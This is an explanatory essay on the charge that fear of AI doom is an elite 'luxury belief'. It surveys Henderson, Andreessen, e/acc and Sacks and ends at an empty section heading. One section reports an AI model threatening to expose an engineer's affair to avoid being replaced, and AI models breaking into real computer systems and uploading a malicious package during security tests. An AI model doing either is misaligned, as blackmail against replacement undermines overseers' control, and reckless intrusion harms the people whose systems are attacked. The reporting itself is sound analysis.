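# The claim that fear of AI doom is elite status signalling

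## What is a "luxury belief", and how could fear of AI be one?

Some technology investors and writers argue that people who fear human extinction from AI do so largely because it marks them as educated and affluent. They call this fear a "luxury belief", meaning an opinion that wins admiration for well-off people while poorer people suffer its consequences.

AI doom concern is the worry that advanced AI could kill all or most people, or permanently end human control of the future. It is narrower than worry about jobs, privacy or misinformation. Its best-known expression is a one-sentence statement from May 2023. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed the statement, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction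 from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Doomer" is the common label, usually hostile, for anyone who takes the possibility seriously.

Much of the money and staff for work on the problem has come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Salon (2024) names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AI by far the biggest risk of the century, as one of EA's largest backers. The people who accuse doomers of holding a luxury belief come mostly from two overlapping groups. The first is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters believe AI and other technology should advance as fast as possible, and its best-known advocate is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The second group, the tech right, is a looser set of investors, founders and writers who support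 fast AI development and have right-wing or libertarian politics. It includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

### Henderson's definition

Rob Henderson, a psychologist who grew up in foster homes and spent several years in the military before going to Yale, coined the phrase "luxury belief" in 2019 to describe his classmates there. His essay *Thorstein Veblen's Theory of the Leisure Class*, first published that November, defines them as opinions that "confer status on the rich at very little cost" and that harm the lower class.

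Thorstein Veblen, the economist in the essay's title, argued in 1899 that people judge wealth by visible waste because they can't see each other's bank balances. Tuxedos, golf and butlers all show that someone can afford them. Henderson adds that luxury goods have become too cheap to signal wealth well, so affluent people now display opinions instead. A rich person can support a policy that would ruin a poor person and withstand its effects, just as someone with $50 can burn $10 but someone with $5 can't. The theory also predicts that once people of lower status copy a belief, it stops distinguishing the elite, who then move on to another.

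Henderson draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu for the idea that "distance from necessity" signals high class and for the view that people absorb class through schooling, language and taste. The 2024 memoir *Troubled* reflects the second idea by defining class mainly by education. It counts as upper class anyone who attends or has graduated from an elite university and has at least one parent who is a graduate. It also softens the definition of luxury beliefs slightly, saying that they "often" inflict costs on the lower classes. *What I've Learned After Four Years on Substack* (2026) gives a shorter definition and stresses that when such beliefs do carry costs, their holders have the money to protect themselves.

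### The police example

Henderson's standard example is the call to "defund the police", which spread after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. His fullest account is *Two Murders—and the Cost of Luxury Beliefs* (The Free Press, October 2023). A YouGov survey found that the highest income group supported defunding the most. Several large cities then cut police budgets, and violent crime rose. Poor people suffered most of it, since by the census figures he cites, the poorest Americans are seven times as likely to be robbed as those earning over $75,000, and twenty times as likely to be sexually assaulted. As he said in a City Journal interview, *Status Anxiety and Social Class*, "The poor reap what the luxury-belief class sows." To explain how a minority opinion became policy, he points to a 2014 study in which strong support among the top tenth of earners doubled a policy's chance of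 adoption, while strong middle-class support had almost no effect.

Henderson usually gives the survey result as a ranking, without percentages. A critical essay, *yet another critique of luxury beliefs*, reports that 32% of people earning $100,000 or more supported defunding the police, against 22% of those earning under $50,000. The gap is real, but about two thirds of the top group did not back defunding, so Henderson's remark in The Free Press that the most affluent sector of society wanted it overstates the result. The same survey showed a wider split between city dwellers (30%) and rural people (12%). Support also depends on how the question is worded. A separate Economist poll, reported in YouGov's *More Americans support reallocating police funds*, found 26% of Americans in favour of defunding the police and 43% in favour of moving some police money to social work and mental health.

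Henderson's definition contains four claims, and a belief could satisfy some of them and fail others:

1. Affluent people hold the belief more often than poorer people do.
2. Holding it raises their standing.
3. Acting on it harms poorer people.
4. The holders escape that harm, a condition called insulation.

Fear of AI could fit the pattern if well-paid graduates around San Francisco worry about extinction more than other people do, and if the worry makes them look serious and far-sighted to one another. They would press for rules that slow AI down, which would delay cheap medical advice, tutoring and economic growth, but they already have doctors, tutors and good incomes. The relevant harm is that of slowing AI, because extinction would kill people of every class. Whether doomers would escape the harm of delay is one of the main points in dispute.

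In *Luxury Beliefs are Real*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes Western environmentalists who campaign to keep genetically modified crops out of poor African countries, in part because nobody they know goes hungry. Accelerationists make nearly the same complaint about people who campaign against AI models.

### Trouble with the concept

Henderson wrote in 2019 that affluent people who advocate drug legalization or open borders are trying to announce their membership of the upper class. He did not measure anyone's motives, and those people would not describe themselves that way. Jay Livingston made this objection in *Old Whine, New Bottle* (2019), within weeks of Henderson's first essay. He added that people who voice an opinion to impress others are more often showing which group they belong to than how high they rank. The difference matters for AI because a programmer might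 pick up a fear of AI doom from friends and win their approval by it, without gaining status with anyone else.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mounk calls the concept's most trenchant critic, doubts that luxury beliefs confer status at all. She asks who would gain more status at a cocktail party, a guest who mentions a school only the very rich can get into or a guest who wants to defund the police. Mounk answers that people use opinions to compete for status with near-equals. A lawyer doesn't need them to outrank a mailman, but might use them to outrank a doctor whose children attend the same school.

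Henderson has softened his claim about motive. In the Free Press article, he allows that luxury beliefs can come from malice, good intentions or naivety, and by 2026 he was writing that most people who hold them are sincere, though he has met some who say such things to protect a reputation or a career. He also says that people misuse the term, and he is writing a book, due in late 2027, partly to correct this. His concession about sincerity is sensible, but it means that the status motive must usually operate without the holders noticing, and a critic can't establish it by pointing to who they are. Mounk would drop status from the definition altogether. He defines a luxury belief as one whose effects people have never thought through because they don't have to live with them, and which they would be much less likely to hold if they did. Under this definition, a schoolteacher in Kansas on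 an average salary can hold a luxury belief.

In *What's Really Wrong with "Luxury Beliefs"*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that these beliefs are not luxuries, because nearly anyone can hold them with little risk to themselves. The harm a person can expect from holding a political opinion is the harm they would suffer if it were adopted, multiplied by the chance that their support brings this about. For nearly everyone that chance is roughly zero, so a high-school dropout can be wrong about crime policy with as little personal risk as a Harvard PhD. Henderson's 2014 study suggests a partial answer, since the opinions of the rich as a group do seem to move policy. That supports the claim that elite beliefs hurt poor people, but not the claim that only the elite can hold them without being harmed.

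Critics also object to Henderson's choice of examples. Noah Smith, in *Are "luxury beliefs" a real thing?*, argues that Henderson groups together fancy vocabulary, personal views on marriage and drugs, and policy opinions, although they have very different kinds of costs. The examples also come mostly from the campus left. *Yet another critique of luxury beliefs* notes that in 2020 people earning $100,000 or more voted for Donald Trump over Joe Biden by 54% to 42%, while those earning under $50,000 favored Biden, and asks whether Henderson would call supporting Trump a luxury belief. It also estimates that his definition of the upper class covers about 1% of Americans, whereas his evidence comes from surveys that group people by broad income bands or by whether they have a degree. Henderson does give one example from outside the campus left, technology executives who promote addictive devices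 but restrict them at home. He writes that these executives often profit from the fallout as well as escaping it.

### Two tests

Margaret Samahita, an economist at University College Dublin, ran the most direct test. Her 2024 paper *Luxury beliefs* begins with a simple game. Stating an unusual belief costs a high-status person c_H and a low-status person c_L, where c_H is smaller. The speaker gains g in perceived status. If g is below both costs, nobody states the belief. If g is between them, only high-status people state it, so it signals high status. If g is above both, everyone states it, and it no longer signals status. More people should therefore state the belief as g rises.

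Samahita then asked 299 Americans, recruited online and balanced by party, how far they agreed with twelve statements, each of which was either a view that commentators had labelled a luxury belief or the reverse of one. After controls that included political leaning, people earning $125,000 or more scored 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale of agreement with luxury beliefs than those earning under $25,000. Education made no reliable difference. Participants also guessed the status of somebody who held each view, with a small bonus for a correct answer, and they tended to picture holders of luxury beliefs as students. They were 18 percentage points more likely to think that a person with a luxury belief was attending college than a person with the opposite view, and 18 points more likely to place that person in the lowest income band.

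In a second experiment, with 534 people, half learned that a partner would see their answers and half learned that the partner would not. The two groups' answers did not detectably differ. Samahita is cautious about this result because the partners were nearly anonymous. She also allows that the beliefs may carry status inside elite universities, where Henderson says he found them, and her sample can't rule that out. Her results do count against the broader claim that these opinions signal high status to the general public.

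Zach Goldberg's *Is Defunding the Police a “Luxury Belief”?* (2022), written for the conservative Manhattan Institute, looked only at policing and only at Democrats, and its results are more favourable to Henderson. Support for cutting police spending rose with income. But when income, education and ideology were each examined with the other two held constant, going from the bottom income band to the top added about 10 percentage points, whereas going from a high-school education to a bachelor's degree added about 23 and going from "moderate" to "liberal" about 22. The finding on insulation from crime fits the theory less well. Where violent crime was high, support for defunding generally fell among non-white Democrats and held up among white ones, and living in a segregated neighbourhood did not explain the difference. White Democrats who lived near the danger kept the belief, which looks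 more like conviction than a pose made possible by distance from the consequences. The lesson for AI is that an opinion can sound elite, and even be more common among the educated, while income explains rather little of it. Finding out which way opinion on AI leans requires surveys about AI.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Critics of doomers often use a second theory, and Andreessen has used both. In "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*, the economist Bruce Yandle argued that regulation tends to last when some supporters have moral reasons for it and others profit from it. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied a moral argument that politicians could repeat in public,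 the bootleggers made the money, and the two groups didn't have to talk to each other.

In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are large companies that would welcome licences too expensive for small rivals. The two groups are harder to separate than they were with liquor, because one person could belong to both. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* notes that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction.

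Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes, whereas Henderson's explains why a person holds an opinion. Yandle's Baptists are sincere, needn't be rich, and gain no prestige from their stand, while his bootleggers want money rather than admiration. We therefore can't infer whether fear of AI is fashionable from evidence that a company would profit from AI licensing.

Writers who attack doomers tend to switch between these ideas and several others, sometimes within a paragraph. Some of the charges conflict, since a cynic who talks up extinction to sell software is unlikely to belong to a cult. Between them, these writers make at least five charges, and the luxury-belief charge combines the ones about status and class.

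- Status: people voice AI doom concern, knowingly or not, because it shows that they belong to an admired group. If so, they should voice it more readily in front of that group, and gain by it.
- Profit: companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, or to win rules that burden competitors.
- Power: a small circle uses the fear to gain authority over AI, or over governments. Here the thing to examine is who would be in charge under the rules that doomers propose.
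- Cult membership: doomers belong to a closed community with a prophecy at its centre. An essay from the Social Science Research Council reads stories of AI apocalypse this way, as a sequence that runs from a corrupt present through prophecy and tribulation to a moment when humanity's survival is at stake.
- Class: affluent people hold the belief and poorer people pay for it. This charge needs survey data by income and education, together with some account of who would lose if AI slowed down.

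## What did Marc Andreessen say about people who fear AI?

Marc Andreessen made most of these charges in a single essay of nearly 7,000 words, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He had co-written Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape before starting the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm posted the essay on June 6, 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. In it, Andreessen promised every child an endlessly patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, then asked why so many people were frightened instead. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

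### The June 2023 essay

Andreessen first argues that AI has set off a moral panic, "a social contagion" like those he says greeted electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He concedes that a panic can grow up around a legitimate concern, so the earlier panics don't settle whether this one is justified. This argument has little to do with status, since fear can spread from person to person without anyone gaining by it.

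Andreessen then uses Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, but his example is 1920s Prohibition rather than the Sunday liquor laws. He grants that the Baptists of AI are sincere: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." His bootleggers are the chief executives of AI companies. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Reformers wanted it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the same banks are now much larger.

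He then suggests that the two groups overlap, writing that a cynic would count anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" as a probable bootlegger. One of his links for this leads to Stanford. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed the link and found researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern, which makes them a poor example of people paid to attack it.

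Andreessen writes that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. He answers that AI has no goals and that nobody can test the fear. He then returns to motives, which he says he would not normally do, because he considers the believers' position unusually extreme. He offers three explanations for it.

One of Andreessen's explanations is that confessing guilt can be a way of boasting. He quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's anguish over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this view, researchers who warn that their work could end the world are telling everyone how important it is. Andreessen thinks this explains why some people keep building and funding a technology they call deadly.

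This is the closest Andreessen comes in the essay to alleging status signalling, and it applies only to people who build or fund AI. The prestige is that of an inventor, which has nothing to do with class and does not harm the poor. The charge also fits some of his own examples badly. He links to a news story about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton did express some regret about his life's work, as Oppenheimer did, but he also gave up his job, so his actions matched his words. Von Neumann's joke also works only because the bomb was real. If AI researchers are doing what Oppenheimer did, the danger they confess to is presumably real too.

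Andreessen's next explanation is money. He describes a profession of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers who are "paid to be doomers", and he tells readers to treat their statements accordingly. A salary could well make someone slow to change their mind, but it is a weaker explanation of how they came to hold the view. He has just mentioned believers who claim to have studied the subject for decades, which would mean they started when it paid very little.

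Andreessen's longest explanation is that "AI risk" has become a cult. He says this is obvious to everyone in the Bay Area but probably to nobody outside it. California has produced thousands of cults, most of them harmless, and he thinks this one has drawn in "fringe characters", industry experts and rich donors, who until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. To argue that it is an apocalypse cult, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a great upheaval will transform society and reward the faithful, and adds AI in square brackets. In his version, the "fundamental transformation of society" is the arrival of AI, and the purified world that follows is a world of AI bans.

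The method is loose enough to fit his own essay, in which he also expects AI to transform society, promises a "machine version of infinite love", and calls the engineers building it heroes. The cult charge also fits poorly with the idea of elite status. Andreessen writes that cults can give alienated people a home, which suggests outsiders looking for company more than graduates trying to impress their peers. A cult member may win approval inside the group, but that signals belonging, which Jay Livingston distinguished from signalling rank.

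### Who are the "coastal elites"?

The essay does attack an elite, in a passage that is easy to misread. In a separate section, on whether AI will ruin society, Andreessen says that the supporters of "trust and safety" and of "AI alignment" come from a "very narrow slice of the global population", the American coastal elites. He tells readers who belong to that group that most people in the world neither share their ideology nor want them to win.

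"Trust and safety" is the technology industry's name for policing harmful content. Andreessen uses "alignment" to mean a similar effort to stop AI from producing hate speech and misinformation. Researchers mostly use the word more broadly, for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and people who fear extinction use it constantly. Andreessen separates the two groups, though a reader who knows the broader usage could take the passage as a description of doomers. He says that people who worry about AI killing everyone are annoyed by the change in vocabulary, and that some now want to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

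The section ends by warning about a "small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers", a warning that Fortune (2023) also connected with hate speech and misinformation. Jacobs doubts that the people who worry about AI are the ones who want speech codes. His counterexample is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who "ain't exactly woke" and is the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone.

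Andreessen discusses harm to poorer people in another section, on inequality. He argues that housing, education and health care drive inequality because governments keep new technology out of them, and that the real danger is "that we will not allow AI to be used to reduce inequality". He doesn't single out people who fear extinction for blame. The essay therefore contains most of the parts of a luxury-belief charge, but he directs them at different people.

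### "Luxury beliefs" in the manifesto and the podcast

Four months later, Andreessen used Henderson's phrase "luxury beliefs" in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and applied Henderson's idea of insulation to experts in general. The manifesto ends with a list of enemies. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) recounts that one of them is the worldview of the "know-it-all credentialed expert", who indulges in "abstract theories, luxury beliefs, social engineering" and plays God with other people's lives "with total insulation from the consequences".

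404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* quotes another sentence from the manifesto, in which Andreessen says a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades against technology and against life, under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Elsewhere he says that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Meyer asks whether anyone is seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen makes of the lives that AI might end.

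That October, Andreessen explained what he meant by the phrase in a conversation with his business partner Ben Horowitz, which a16z reposted in January 2026 as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026). Horowitz began with a TechCrunch article whose writers had asked when Andreessen last spoke to a poor person. He said Andreessen grew up without money in a tiny Wisconsin town and went to bad public schools, while the writers had gone to expensive schools. Andreessen called the article a classic example of what Henderson means by a luxury belief. He was criticizing people who doubt that free markets help the poor, and he later used the idea against people who think everyone would flourish if nobody had to work.

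Andreessen defines a luxury belief as a view about how society should be ordered, held by someone in a comfortable position, which is incorrect and would be disastrous for other people but not for the holder. Unlike Henderson's definition, his leaves out status, which makes it close to Yascha Mounk's, and requires the belief to be incorrect. Because of that requirement, nobody can use the label to show that a belief is incorrect. A critic would first have to establish that the danger from AI is small, and calling the fear a luxury belief would then disparage the people who hold it without adding to the argument.

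Near the end of the podcast, Andreessen complained that AI practitioners were making extreme predictions and getting undeserved credit for them, because inventors are bad at foreseeing how people will use their inventions. He said Thomas Edison expected people to buy phonographs to hear sermons. The two men then said that very clever people in universities and laboratories can talk themselves into wild political beliefs when they lose touch with the real world, and that this was now happening in AI. The manifesto's sentence about luxury beliefs also describes its experts as "disconnected from the real world", so Andreessen probably had AI doomers among them in mind, though he didn't say so.

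Andreessen came closest to calling fear of AI a fashion in an interview that autumn with James Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. He said that the manifesto criticised "our elite culture, not our mass culture". He thought some people who spread fear of AI were true believers in a deeper anti-technology worldview, while others had got caught up in it because it was "the trendy thing of the moment" and were repeating "what they think the smart people are saying". He also compared the deaths that would follow from holding back AI in medicine to shootings.

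Together, those remarks describe an elite opinion that some people adopt to sound clever and that leads to other people's deaths, which is most of Henderson's theory. But Andreessen never combined them himself, and he didn't call fear of extinction a luxury belief in either essay, in the podcast or in the Pethokoukis interview. Attributing the claim to him is an inference, though a reasonable one.

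### Does AI have goals, and can anyone test the fear?

Andreessen's arguments about the risk itself deserve more attention than his remarks about cults. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He reasons that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, AI wants nothing because it isn't alive, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He does accept the danger that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI, and he would counter it with existing laws and AI built for defence.

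AI may well have no goals if having one requires feelings or an evolved drive to survive. But concern about AI doom requires only a system that keeps choosing steps towards some result, including steps its owners would have forbidden. AI companies have since reported behaviour of that sort. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where the model learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair.

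Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

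None of these models tried to kill anyone, and a person had given each one its task. The incidents are evidence against Andreessen's assurance that people control AI, but much weaker evidence against his view that it has no desire to kill. Lehmann (2026) discussed the incidents with Jerry Kaplan in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and Kaplan still thinks the doomers are mistaken.

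Andreessen also argues that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but the prediction depends on smaller claims that people can test, such as whether a model will break rules to finish a task or act against the people who run it. His complaint was stronger in June 2023, when there was little evidence on these claims. Several results since then have matched what doomers expected. The inference from a reckless hacking agent to human extinction is still disputed, and his question about the danger zone is still a good one.

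### What he said in 2026

*Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary of a podcast from that May, reports him saying that Anthropic had traced Claude's blackmail to doomer writing in the model's training data. In his account, doomers had written stories about murderous machines, and the model had learned to behave like the machines in them. He also criticised Anthropic for campaigning on fear of the product it was building.

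The argument cleverly makes the doomers a cause of the danger they warn about. But Andreessen also concedes something to them, because if he is right, a model, unlike a toaster, can pick up a harmful pattern that its makers never chose and then act on it. He could reply, correctly, that imitating a villain is different from wanting to be one, but that difference wouldn't help the engineer.

In the same podcast he dismissed polls that show hostility to AI as products of leading questions and an unfriendly press, and said that people's heavy use of AI shows what they really think. He had made a similar point about technology to Pethokoukis in 2023, but he also cited surveys by Gallup and Edelman in which large technology companies did well. In 2026 he still accepted a poll that ranked AI 29th among Americans' concerns. His picture of a fearful elite and a contented public depends on this evidence,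 but he accepts surveys mainly when they agree with him.

According to a16z's summaries of his other interviews from that year, Andreessen described his opponents as mistaken rather than cultish. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026) attributes common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) discusses public fear of automation and surveillance, which is different from fear of AI doom. Andreessen was no less hopeful about AI than before, telling the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in *Marc Andreessen* (2026) that "AI is the philosopher stone," an image he had also used in the manifesto.

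### Motives, including his own

One objection to the three explanations is that they commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where it came from or why people hold it. Jacobs makes this objection in his notes on Andreessen's essay, though he himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He writes that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" does not answer the question of whether AI will kill us all. He overstates his case when he says that Andreessen only called people names, because Andreessen first makes arguments about goals and testing. Jacobs also uses insults himself, calling Andreessen dishonest. But his main point holds, because whether Andreessen's two arguments are sound doesn't depend on whether the people who fear AI are in a cult.

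Motives matter when people ask to be believed on authority. The extinction statement contained no argument, so its force came from the people who signed it, and readers can fairly ask what those people stood to gain. If they stood to gain something, that is a reason to trust them less and look for better evidence, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated these questions separately in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not survive another five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) called such scenarios absurd. He also defended Coxon against people who had spread falsehoods about his time at Anthropic and, without real evidence, cast him as a Democratic operative.

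Andreessen dislikes this treatment when he receives it. He told Horowitz that most attacks on the manifesto had been attacks on him, and that a smug reading would be that his critics had no counterarguments. But his investments in AI do raise questions about his motives. Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that AI is central to many of the startups he backs. His firm manages over $90 billion, according to the interviewer Harry Stebbings in a conversation transcribed by Versolexis. Jacobs points out that Andreessen makes more money the more AI succeeds, and that he questions everyone's motives but his own. Rules that burden small AI companies would hurt a16z's investments, so the firm has a financial interest in opposing them, just as bootleggers have one in supporting regulation. Andreessen may have invested in AI because he believed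 in it. Safety researchers may likewise have taken their jobs because they were already worried, but he doesn't consider this when he calls them paid doomers.

The firm also spends heavily on politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. That year a16z fought a California AI safety bill. The blogger Scott Alexander, in passages collected as *Andreessen Horowitz*, called the firm's campaign confrontational and dishonest, though he suspected that other opponents had more political clout. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the firm was among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. By June 2026, when CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) advertised an interview with him, Andreessen was advising the President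 as a member of the White House council on science and technology.

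## How did effective accelerationists and other writers develop the charge?

Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, a year before Andreessen's essay. He has since accused doomers of anxiety, conformity and, most often, helping somebody seize power, but hardly ever of seeking status. The class argument came mainly from a magazine columnist and a free-market essayist, each of whom made only part of it.

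### Verdon on "AGI alarmists" and power

In July 2022 Verdon and a pseudonymous co-founder, bayeslord, set out the movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from physics, describing life as matter that has become good at capturing energy and using it to survive and multiply. They say intelligence makes life better at this, and they count markets as a kind of intelligence because markets move resources towards whatever works. They argue that this process depends on variety, so heavy regulation and "fear-mongering" about a new technology hold civilization back.

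The notes end with replies to "AGI alarmists", people who fear artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what a human mind can). None of the replies concerns the alarmists' motives or social class. One argues that human intelligence would never have evolved if every species among our ancestors had feared the branches that might replace it. This does little to reassure someone who fears that machines will replace us. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist in the notes, so he disagrees with doomers partly about whether losing humanity would matter if something more intelligent survived, although he has since said that he expects people to merge with AI. A reader replied under the post with an analogy to a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

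The notes also warn that central control fails once someone corrupts the people at the top, and Verdon's later charge about power grew from this warning. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to EA, briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Fortune (2023) quoted Verdon's claim that the plan of EAs and doomers had always been to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He advised founders to pick boards friendly to e/acc.

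He gave the full argument a month later on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He argued that perfect safety is unreachable, so anyone who demands it can always ask for a little more surveillance or authority. An institution strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere would also attract people who want to use it for themselves, and the public would go along because frightened people hand control to the government more readily. Safety was therefore "the perfect cover for centralization of power", he said, though he added that he wasn't calling it corrupt yet. He said that EA had begun as a healthy community of engineers and intellectuals, then built organisations and gained influence over governments and AI companies, until it became "the perfect cover to acquire tons of power, and capital".

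"Cover" suggests that somebody knows the stated reason is false, and Verdon didn't say who. His argument is better without the word, because sincere people can build a powerful institution that less sincere people later capture. Anyone designing an AI regulator should worry about that, but the argument is about how to limit the regulator's power and doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

Fridman asked Verdon for his probability that AI kills all or most humans. Verdon declined to give one because the future is too chaotic to predict, and said that neurotic people picture disasters all day and mistake them for a fair sample of what might happen. But he then called the concentration of AI in a few hands one of the biggest existential risks, and much likelier than the doomers' scenarios. His objection about chaos applies equally to that estimate, and a hostile psychologist could also attribute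 his fear of tyranny to neuroticism. He made a stronger point when he challenged doomers to lay out each step on the way to extinction and give it a probability, since a sceptic could then say which step looks wrong.

Verdon told Fridman that he had posted under a pseudonym so that people would judge his ideas apart from his job and status. Doomers could reasonably ask people to judge their ideas the same way.

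### Verdon on status

Verdon's most direct remark about status was about large technology companies. In *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024), the writer Nadia Asparouhova quotes his complaint that they select for "pure status-seekers rather than builders". He had just left such a company, sold his car and moved in with his parents to build computers. He was criticising careerist engineers, whatever they thought about extinction. He came a little closer to accusing doomers of seeking status when he told Fridman that e/acc had hidden its ideas in jokes as camouflage against status-seekers, since nobody can argue with a cartoon frog and keep their dignity. He probably meant doomers among others.

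The physicist Steve Hsu interviewed Verdon in June 2026 at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley, for the Manifold episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. By then Verdon was describing doomers as people with rather low status. He said that someone who builds useful technology gets capital and status in return, whereas a "full doomer" ends up "renting a shed in the middle of nowhere" and drops out of the culture. This conflicts with Henderson's theory, which requires fear of AI doom to bring people status.

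He did describe a social pressure to believe in AI doom. He told Manifold that if all your friends are effective altruists, giving up the belief means losing your tribe, which the brain treats as a threat to survival. This plausibly explains why some people in Berkeley don't change their minds. But it concerns belonging rather than status, and it would apply equally to an accelerationist whose friends all share his opinions.

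Verdon was also gentler about motives than he had been in 2023. He told EAs that he knew they meant well, but that he suspected their bosses, or their bosses' bosses, of exploiting them. He said leaders of AI labs had used "this cult" to recruit very clever people. He predicted that a "parasitic class" would capture any central authority over AI by appealing to other people's decency. He gave doomers some credit for the AI boom, because they had described human-level AI so vividly that the lab leaders saw a product in it. Salon had made a similar point in 2024, as a criticism of the doomers.

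Status did matter to e/acc in another way. According to Asparouhova, Verdon said he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes" to cure the self-hatred he saw in large companies. By the end of 2023, according to Fortune (2023), members of the Silicon Valley elite such as Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, were adding "e/acc" to their profiles on X. Putting the label next to their names was a clear example of the signalling that e/acc accused others of.

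### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, took the argument into government as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. His first notable attack, in August 2025, was on the substance of the doom argument. He declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported, because five American companies were competing closely and no single model was pulling far ahead. Close competition is evidence against a catastrophe in which one system gets far ahead of all the others, but not against one in which rivals cut corners on safety to keep up.

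Fortune (2025) reported that by November Sacks was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money", most of it from EA donors. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in many ways besides the presence of EA donors, and people can doubt AI's benefits without having thought about extinction. The figures also fit poorly with the idea of a luxury belief, because expressing suspicion of AI won't mark anyone as elite if it is as common in America as Sacks thinks.

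According to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, he also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would help it and stifle newcomers, which is the role of the bootlegger in Yandle's account. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Sacks warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race. By August he had left his White House post and was saying that Anthropic's chief executive wanted, in the words of a Fortune headline, a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Sacks was talking about money, regulation and national rivalry in these statements, and he did not accuse doomers of seeking status.

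The entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) reduced the profit charge to a slogan in *The death of humanity*, writing that everyone selling the story of humanity's end "is selling you something". The media scholar David Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, disagrees about the worried insiders in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He writes that they believe what they are saying, but that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. Karpf's position is more careful because it doesn't require him to know what anybody secretly thinks.

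### Writers who blame the educated elite

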